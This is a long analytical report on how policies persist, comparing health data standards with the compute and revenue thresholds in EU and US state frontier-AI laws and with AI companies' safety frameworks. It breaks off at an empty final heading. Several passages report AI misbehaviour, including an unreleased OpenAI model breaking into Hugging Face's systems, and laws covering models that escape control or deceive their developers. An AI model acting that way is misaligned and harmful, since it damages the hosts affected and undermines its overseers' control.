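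Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, studied how much difference passing a policy makes decades later (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). The study followed more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900. A measure that won 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that won 49.5 percent, so any later difference between the measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should come mainly from the result of the vote.

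After a hundred years, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force in some version, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Most of the failed proposals that eventually became law did so in the first few decades. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) also found that narrowly defeated proposals tend to return, in this case in votes on preserving land. Places where such a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums.

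The hundred-year figures can come only from votes held in the early twentieth century. The study also recorded whether a policy was law, so a rule that officials never enforce, like the fines for unreported trials, would count as surviving. Freitas-Groff found that proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so early decisions may have a smaller effect there.

The two sets of figures can both be right. The risk of a programme changing or ending fell after the first decade. If it had stayed at 4.5 percent a year, only 1 in 100 programmes would be left intact after a century. Berry, Burden and Howell also counted large changes as well as closures, while Freitas-Groff counted a revised policy as still in force. An early rule can therefore change a good deal and still shape what comes later.

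Researchers also disagree about why policies last. Washington Monthly's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes a common view among political scientists, close to Paul Pierson's, that a law creates groups who organise to defend it. Freitas-Groff found little sign of this. The explanation that best fit the data was that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote, so few try to reverse the result.

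Patashnik's own research in *Reforms at Risk* consists of six case studies of reforms that, according to Kelman (2008) in *How to sustain reforms*, served the general public without the backing of powerful groups. Patashnik argues that such reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups. Airline deregulation is an example. Congress closed the agency that had set fares, and airlines rebuilt their routes around hubs, so by the mid-1980s little of the old system was left to go back to. Six cases can illustrate how this happens, but they are too few to establish how often it does.

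In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover very large medical bills, and charged better-off older people up to $800 a year for it. They protested, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989, before many of the benefits had begun. Scheffler (2024) found a similar pattern within the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act survived, but Congress and the courts removed or cut back several of its main provisions. Congress repealed the Act's tax on expensive employer health plans in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

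### Twelve health choices compared

The table sets the survivors beside the choices that gave way.

| Choice | Who must act for it to change | What depends on it | Who would lose from change | Continues if nobody acts? | Revision procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL7 version 2 | Both ends of every connection | Most links between hospital systems | Hospitals that must rebuild links | Yes | Yes, but new versions are optional | In use since 1988 |
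| Record systems bought with HITECH money | Each hospital; vendors for the interfaces | Nearly every hospital's records | Vendors, and hospitals that must retrain staff | Yes | Yes, through certification | Most systems remain, with interfaces opened by 2022 |
| Version 5010 billing formats | Insurers, providers and clearinghouses together | Nearly all electronic medical claims | Small practices | Yes | Yes, but slow | Required since 2012 |
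| Ban on a patient identifier | Both chambers of Congress | Very little | Privacy campaigners | No | A vote every year | Renewed since 1998 |
| HIPAA's list of covered entities | Congress | Compliance programmes and later privacy laws | App makers | Yes | New law only | Unchanged at its core since 1996 |
| List of 18 identifiers | HHS | Research datasets | Researchers and hospitals | Yes | Yes, unused since 2002 | In force |
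| Journals' registration rule | A dozen journals | Registry records for many thousands of trials | Readers who check trials | Yes | Yes, by editors' agreement | In force since 2005 |
| 510(k) route for devices | Congress; FDA for a single type | About 3,000 clearances a year | Device makers | Yes | Partly | In use since 1976 |
| ICD-9 diagnosis codes | Everyone who bills | Every medical claim | Small practices | Yes | Yes, but slow | Gave way in 2015, after 36 years |
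| 1985 image format | About 20 vendors | A few machines | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes, by committee vote | Gave way in 1993, after 8 years |
| Maine's registration law | One state legislature | Few records | A small state programme | Yes | Ordinary state law | Repealed in 2011, after 6 years |
| Health plan identifier | HHS | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn in 2019, after 7 years |

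These entries are judgements made with knowledge of which standards lasted, so it is tempting to find, for each one that did, a powerful group that would have lost out from its replacement. The cases are also ones that people have written about, so the survival of eight out of twelve doesn't show how often standards usually last.

### What goes with long life

The clearest difference between the standards that were replaced and those that lasted is how much depended on them. Few users or records depended on the image format, Maine's law or the health plan number, and all three were gone within eight years. A great deal has been built on seven of the eight that lasted.

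The standards that lasted have more users partly because they had more time to gain them, so it is fairer to compare standards at the same age. By the eighth year of HL7 version 2, large vendors supported it and hospitals demanded it from suppliers, whereas the 1985 image format had hardly any users at that age. The journals' rule brought thousands of trials into the registry within months. Early uptake therefore seems to separate the standards that lasted from those that were replaced, and an observer could have measured it at the time.

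Long-lived choices also tend to have an organised group that would lose from change, such as the device makers who defend 510(k). The choices that disappeared early had hardly any defenders. Doctors' groups delayed the replacement of ICD-9 by several years but could not stop it.

Having fewer parties involved does not always make a standard easier to replace. Congress alone could redefine a covered entity and has not done so in thirty years, while the whole American billing system moved to ICD-10 in a single day. When everyone must switch together, it matters more whether some organization can set and enforce a deadline. HHS could do this for diagnosis codes because it writes the billing rules and runs Medicare. Nobody has that power over the messages inside a hospital, and HL7 can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it.

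Neither continuing by default nor having a revision procedure does much to distinguish the standards that lasted from those that were replaced. Eleven of the twelve choices continue if nobody acts, including all four that were replaced, and nearly all twelve had some procedure for revision. These procedures led to change only when someone had a strong reason to use them. HHS could amend the list of 18 identifiers by regulation, but has left it unchanged for 24 years. That case fits Freitas-Groff's explanation better than Pierson's, since few people outside research and hospital law offices think about the list.

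### Cases that do not fit

The ban on a patient identifier expires every year, and Congress has renewed it every time, although almost nothing depends on it. An expiry date does little to end a rule if renewing it is easier than arguing about it.

HHS replaced ICD-9 even though it had all the features of a standard that would last. One reason may be that it could not grow. Some of its chapters had run short of unused numbers, so the pressure to replace it rose with every new disease and procedure. By contrast, hospitals could add segments to HL7 version 2, registries could add fields, and each new medical device can serve as the model for another. Even so, the United States did not adopt ICD-10 for billing until 25 years after WHO's members approved it.

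The journals' registration rule has lasted because the editors still want it. There is little lock-in, since a dozen editors could drop the rule at one meeting, and most researchers would save time if they did.

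## Will the compute and revenue thresholds in AI law last?

The first laws on frontier AI had to define whom they covered, as HIPAA did with its list of covered entities. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States based their definitions on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Each addition or multiplication is an *operation*, and a *compute threshold* is the number of operations above which a rule applies. California, New York and Illinois added a second threshold, based on the developer's revenue.

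If a chip can perform a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second and spends 40 percent of its time on useful work, 25,000 of these chips would take about 116 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. They would complete a run of 10^25 operations in less than 12 days.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

Developers cannot be sure what a model can do until they have trained it, but they know in advance how much computing power they have booked. The EU's AI Act relies on this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release.

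*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives two further reasons. For several years, the main way to build a better model was to use more data and computing in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The results were regular enough for regulators to forecast roughly how good a model would be from the data and computing used. Only a few companies could afford enough chips to reach a high threshold, so setting one also spared smaller firms and users the regulatory burden.

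### A number that outlived its rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No model was known to have used that much. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and 10^20 operations a second for data centres. Caputo notes that the order's main thresholds were meant to last only until the commerce secretary defined better ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

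By then the California legislature had used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a strict bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed.

| Text | Compute line | Second test | Harm it targets | Status |
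|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Risks to national security and public safety | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | None | Broad, including risks to fundamental rights | In force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million spent on training compute | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | $100 million spent on training compute | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Replaced before it took effect |
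| California SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | In stages from January 2027 |

The 10^26 threshold stayed the same through every American redraft, while legislators dropped the cost tests and halved the number of casualties required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, describes the executive order's threshold as the reference point most state bills still use. EU negotiators, who were drafting their own chapter when the order was issued, also used it as a benchmark but settled on a figure ten times lower, which GPT-4 and similar models already exceeded.

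The 10^26 threshold has persisted, but not in much the same way as HL7 version 2. A developer in California gains nothing directly when New York uses the same number, and any developer that can count its operations can compare the total with a different threshold. Legislators probably kept 10^26 because it was already familiar and nobody had an obviously better figure. Being first was not enough by itself, since the executive order's thresholds for data centres and biological models do not appear in the three state laws.

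### What the states copied

The laws' wording is similar enough to show how they spread. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from the revoked order. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definition word for word.

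All three laws apply their heavier duties to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The laws match even in small details, such as ending the list of crimes with "theft by false pretense" and not counting a fall in share value as damage to property.

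New York's original bill covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). An earlier draft also had a lower tier for *distilled* models, which developers train on the answers of a larger model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. The change was easy because the law had not taken effect and no company had yet arranged its work around it.

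Illinois was the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Dougherty (2026) reported at the signing that lawmakers said the three states made up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market and presented the laws as a national standard built by states. Shared wording makes it easier for a company to comply in several states, so companies that already comply in one have a reason to want the next to copy it.

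### Just above and just below each line

The developers in this table are invented, and each has trained only one model. The last column assumes that all three state laws are fully in force.

| Developer | Operations | Last year's revenue | European Union | The three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 × 10^24 | $1 billion | Basic duties for general-purpose models | Not covered |
| B | 1.1 × 10^25 | $1 billion | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
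| C | 9 × 10^25 | $50 billion | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
| D | 1.1 × 10^26 | $490 million | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Lighter duties |
| E | 1.1 × 10^26 | $510 million | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Full duties |

In the EU, developer A, whose model is below the compute threshold, may end up with heavier duties than developer B, whose model is above it. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that B can argue that its model's abilities do not justify the systemic-risk label. The Commission can also apply that label to models below the threshold, such as A's (European Commission, 2025).

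The state laws have no such flexibility. C earns about a hundred times as much as D but is not covered, because its model was trained with just under 10^26 operations. If C uses another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and C is fully covered.

D and E differ by $20 million in revenue, but the clauses that set fines in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers such as E. D has duties but faces no fine under those clauses if it ignores them. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up that raised $5 billion, trained a model far beyond 10^26 and sold nothing would be in the same position as D.

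### The case against the number

Caputo's paper appeared when several leading developers were reportedly disappointed by their latest pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by doing more computing at *inference*, when someone uses the finished model. Caputo argued that laws built around pretraining would become less effective just as new sources of risk appeared.

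Pretraining has kept improving despite the prediction that it would hit a wall, but the rest of Caputo's argument does not depend on that prediction. A compute threshold weakens whenever developers can improve a model without many more training operations, and both better training methods and longer reasoning make this possible.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then distills it by training a small model on its answers with 10^24. On a plain reading of the state laws, the small model is not a frontier model, however much of the large model's ability it has gained. A rival that distilled the same large model without permission would not be a frontier developer. New York's draft tier for distilled models, probably a response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, would have covered some of these cases. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the tier because another technique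 could produce small, powerful models that the wording would not cover.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". Lawmakers often cannot define what they care about, so they use something easier to measure, and the law stops working when that measure no longer tracks what they care about. One of the paper's examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected Americans to copy music on digital audio tape recorders and required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties. But the Act's definition of a digital music recording left out computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover it, and acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Congress has never repealed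 the Act. A threshold in AI law could similarly stay in force for decades after it had stopped identifying the models that matter.

The thresholds could also come to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the price of computing halved every three years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10 million in ten years. The old cost test would have excluded that run, but the current state definitions would cover it.

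The revenue threshold will also cover smaller companies over time, because none of the three laws adjusts it for inflation. After twenty years of 3 percent inflation, $500 million would be worth about $277 million in today's dollars.

### The case for keeping it

The Institute for Law & AI uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit to show why a crude rule can still be the better one. Some people drive dangerously below the limit and others safely above it, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A compute threshold has the same advantage, and it determines only whether a developer has to check if its model is dangerous.

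Alternatives to these thresholds are harder to apply. A test of what a model can do has to wait until the model exists, so a developer could not tell before training whether the law would cover it. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Caputo proposes watching other inputs, including data, inference computing and new algorithms, but regulators would find these harder to count than training operations.

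The state definitions also address part of the objection, because they include the compute used for reinforcement learning in the total. They leave out the compute a model uses at inference, but this may not matter for today's leading developers, since they train very large models and earn billions of dollars a year.

The number of models over the threshold is hard to determine. CSIS reported that the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Leading developers rarely publish these figures, so the true numbers were probably higher. This also weakens the claim that thresholds are easy to check, because a developer can count its own operations but outsiders usually have to estimate them.

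The reply is therefore convincing for the largest companies but much less so for a small developer with an efficient model. Newsom raised this concern about smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

### Who can change the thresholds

| Law | Who reviews it | When | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
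| EU AI Act | European Commission | When necessary | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | By 1 January 2027, then every year | The legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Every year from January 2028 | The legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency management agency | By 1 January 2029, then every year | The legislature |

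The EU has the quickest procedure. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that it could change the figure or introduce further thresholds.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre (2025) published six outside studies to help identify and classify such models by their compute, capabilities and risks. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and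 EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The amendments do not appear to have changed the compute threshold, since the Commission's online text of Article 51 still gives 10^25 floating-point operations.

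The EU's experience with its compute threshold resembles HHS's with HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, which HHS has long left unchanged. The EU faces more pressure to act, because every developer that newly crosses 10^25 FLOP has a reason to want a higher threshold, and hardly anyone has a commercial reason to ask for a lower one. If the Commission changes the threshold, it will therefore probably raise it and designate any dangerous small models individually.

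State reviewers can only recommend a change, much as NCVHS advises HHS on billing formats. New York's office can make rules to carry out its Act and can consider extra reporting requirements, but the 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk. The final version includes only a finding that further legislation may be needed in that case.

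California's first review is due within four weeks. By law, the Department of Technology must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria favour counting operations over testing abilities, so the department is more likely to suggest a new compute threshold than a new way of defining the models covered. It must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that fits the Act's purposes.

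### What the definitions leave out

The state laws apply to the developer, as HIPAA applies to the organisation that bills. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that gives someone else's model control of a power station therefore has no duties under the law. New York also exempts universities' academic research and Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

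The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model for 30,000 frauds of $50,000 each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold. The EU covers more, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and it counts a single death as a serious incident.

Models that developers keep for their own use are a harder case. The state definitions cover them, because catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the duty to publish a report on a model begins only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. So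 the public may learn nothing about a model that a company uses heavily in its own research.

The EU's position is less clear. The definition reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that a model it never sells stays in that category. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume this, because the Act may still apply to models they never release. In a document on planned guidance, the European Commission acknowledges that people need help applying the Act's research exemptions. The Commission can clarify how it reads these exemptions, but only the EU's legislators can change them.

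### Federal override

A federal law could replace all three state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

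The states planned for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three state laws let developers meet some of their duties by following equivalent federal rules. Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also include independent audits.

Maine's trial registration law shows how quickly a state law can disappear once a federal one covers similar ground. But the revoked executive order suggests that the 10^26 threshold could survive even if the state laws did not. CSIS reports that the states' core provisions are already inspiring a possible federal bill, and members of Congress drafting one would find that number in three working statutes. They might choose a different figure, as the EU's negotiators did, or return to a cost test. If Congress wrote a number into the law, changing it later would take another Act, unless the law also let an agency update it.

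## Which early duties on AI developers have lasted so far?

A developer that crosses the thresholds mostly has to do what the leading developers had already promised. CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All nine called for a published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks and steps to reduce them. The strictest bills failed, and the ones closest to existing company practice became law.

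### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's public account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached a new level, Anthropic had to put that level's protections in place before training or releasing it further. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later.

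In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and to set limits on the risk they would tolerate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Twenty companies have signed.

California's SB 53 made part of the voluntary Seoul commitments compulsory from January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, whereas the Seoul commitments had no penalties. But the statute sets no limits on risk and never requires a developer to stop developing or deploying a model. New York and Illinois follow the same pattern.

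The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out how a developer can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, send their framework to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The code keeps more of the Seoul promise than the state laws do, although each developer still defines "acceptable" for itself.

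### What the companies rewrote

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them between February and July 2026. The changelog in the latest version (2026) lists the differences.

| Version | Weakened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months (now six); a required sixfold safety margin in testing; an automatic upgrade of protections for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
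| 2.1, March 2025 | The promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection of models against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to stop regardless of rivals; fixed lists of safeguards for future models | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and some outside review |
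| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | | A say for Anthropic's oversight trust in choosing outside reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Access to unredacted risk reports for all regular-clearance staff (now at least 200 employees) | A duty to disclose when the public version leaves something out |

Some of these changes had good reasons. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold margin. It lengthened the interval, explaining that rushing made the tests worse, and dropped the margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. But it is much harder for an outsider to check whether a company has made a "strong argument" for safety, the standard Anthropic now uses for future models, than whether it tested a model within three months. Anthropic concedes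 that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment looks like.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how hard such limits are to write. The company defined it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the overall pace of progress. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one. If progress would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it reasons that a steady pace does not indicate runaway progress. AI would still account for much of the gain in that case.

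OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The first version also covered persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation and had made considering the problem voluntary.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were nearing the "critical" thresholds it had imagined in 2023. It also paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it rated its Astra model critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). The old framework had therefore changed what the company did.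 But OpenAI began rewriting its strictest rules just as they started to apply, when it had the most to gain from softer ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal duties in documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet SB 53 and the EU Code. A company can therefore weaken its best-known promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

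### The promise to stop

Anthropic's pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind lasted 29 months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the careless ones would set the pace of development. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

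Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over every rival, or if all rivals at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. If every developer adopted these conditions, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful, and none would have to stop first.

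Anthropic had always been free to revise the earlier policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. But many people outside the company had understood the policy as a firm promise, and some saw the change as a serious breach of trust.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well the model follows people's intentions and values) and could extend the delay in January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest investors punish caution.

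Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues that the industry should slow down. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's show that companies sometimes pause without a binding pledge. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether six weeks was enough.

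### Model reports

In 2019 researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed that developers publish a short *model card* with each model, describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people, such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. In March 2023 OpenAI published a much longer *system card* with GPT-4, which covered the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists system cards among the methods OpenAI described to the British government in October 2023.

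When the reports were voluntary, companies could decide which models needed one. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

SB 53 requires developers to provide a *transparency report* by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe any role outside evaluators played. A system card that contains this information meets this requirement, so the leading companies had little to change. The law does not require separate results for different groups of people, which were central to the 2019 proposal.

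The EU Code requires a more detailed report than the public one required in California, but the developer sends the EU report to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

Some voluntary reporting has gone further than either law. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admitted in the August report that for 11 months it had run contractors' conversations with its models, 133 million exchanges in all, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The company also downgraded a verdict from its February report.

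Other developers disclose less. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological terrorism.

### Incident reports

The duty to report incidents comes more from lawmakers than from companies. It appears in most of the legislation that CSIS compared, but not consistently in the industry's own texts. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same period some data breach rules set.

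| Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California and Illinois | 15 days |
| New York | 72 hours |
| All three states, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code: a death | 10 days |
| EU Code: harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

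Suppose all these rules are in force, and a developer learns at noon on 1 March that its model has shut down part of a European power grid and injured an engineer, who is now safe. It must report to the EU's AI Office by 3 March, to New York by noon on 4 March, and to California and Illinois by 16 March. Under the Code, it must also update its EU report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then file a final report within 60 days.

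These incident reports duplicate one another, but they don't conflict the way two billing formats do. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU also requires the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and an analysis of the cause. Because people write these reports in ordinary language, the EU version would supply most of what the states need.

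Differences in how the rules define an incident cause more trouble than differences in report format. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Code's five-day deadline could apply to a similar break-in, unless the AI Act's research exemptions cover the test. California's definition generally requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The same break-in could therefore be recorded in Europe but not in California, which would make any count of AI incidents hard to interpret. Written descriptions also have to be read and sorted by hand, as researchers found when comparing trial outcomes in the registries.

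### Outside testing

OpenAI let outsiders, including the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before its release. After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

These agreements lasted through a change of US president, though Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI has since added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

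By then the White House was considering a stronger requirement. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in April because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A senior official spoke of a process in which companies would release future models only after proving them safe. The executive order that President Trump signed in June was much weaker, and let companies choose whether to give the government access to their models before release.

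The voluntary scheme may have more force than its text suggests. On 12 June, the government used export controls to block access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for anyone who was not an American citizen. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Companies that saw this happen have a strong reason to volunteer for testing.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the scheme because the White House does not plan to publish its framework for examining models, and only a select group of companies knows the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino,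 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Legislators in New York, California and Illinois have all tried to make outside checks on AI developers compulsory, but only Illinois kept the requirement. New York's legislators removed it from their bill after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. Large developers in both states must instead disclose whether they used outside evaluators. In Illinois, large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, so no auditor has yet had to carry one out.

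Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by bringing in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei wants Congress to require these evaluators, along with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. A company that already meets a standard has a commercial reason to want it imposed on rivals, although that doesn't make the standard a bad one.

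### Comparing a new model with an old one

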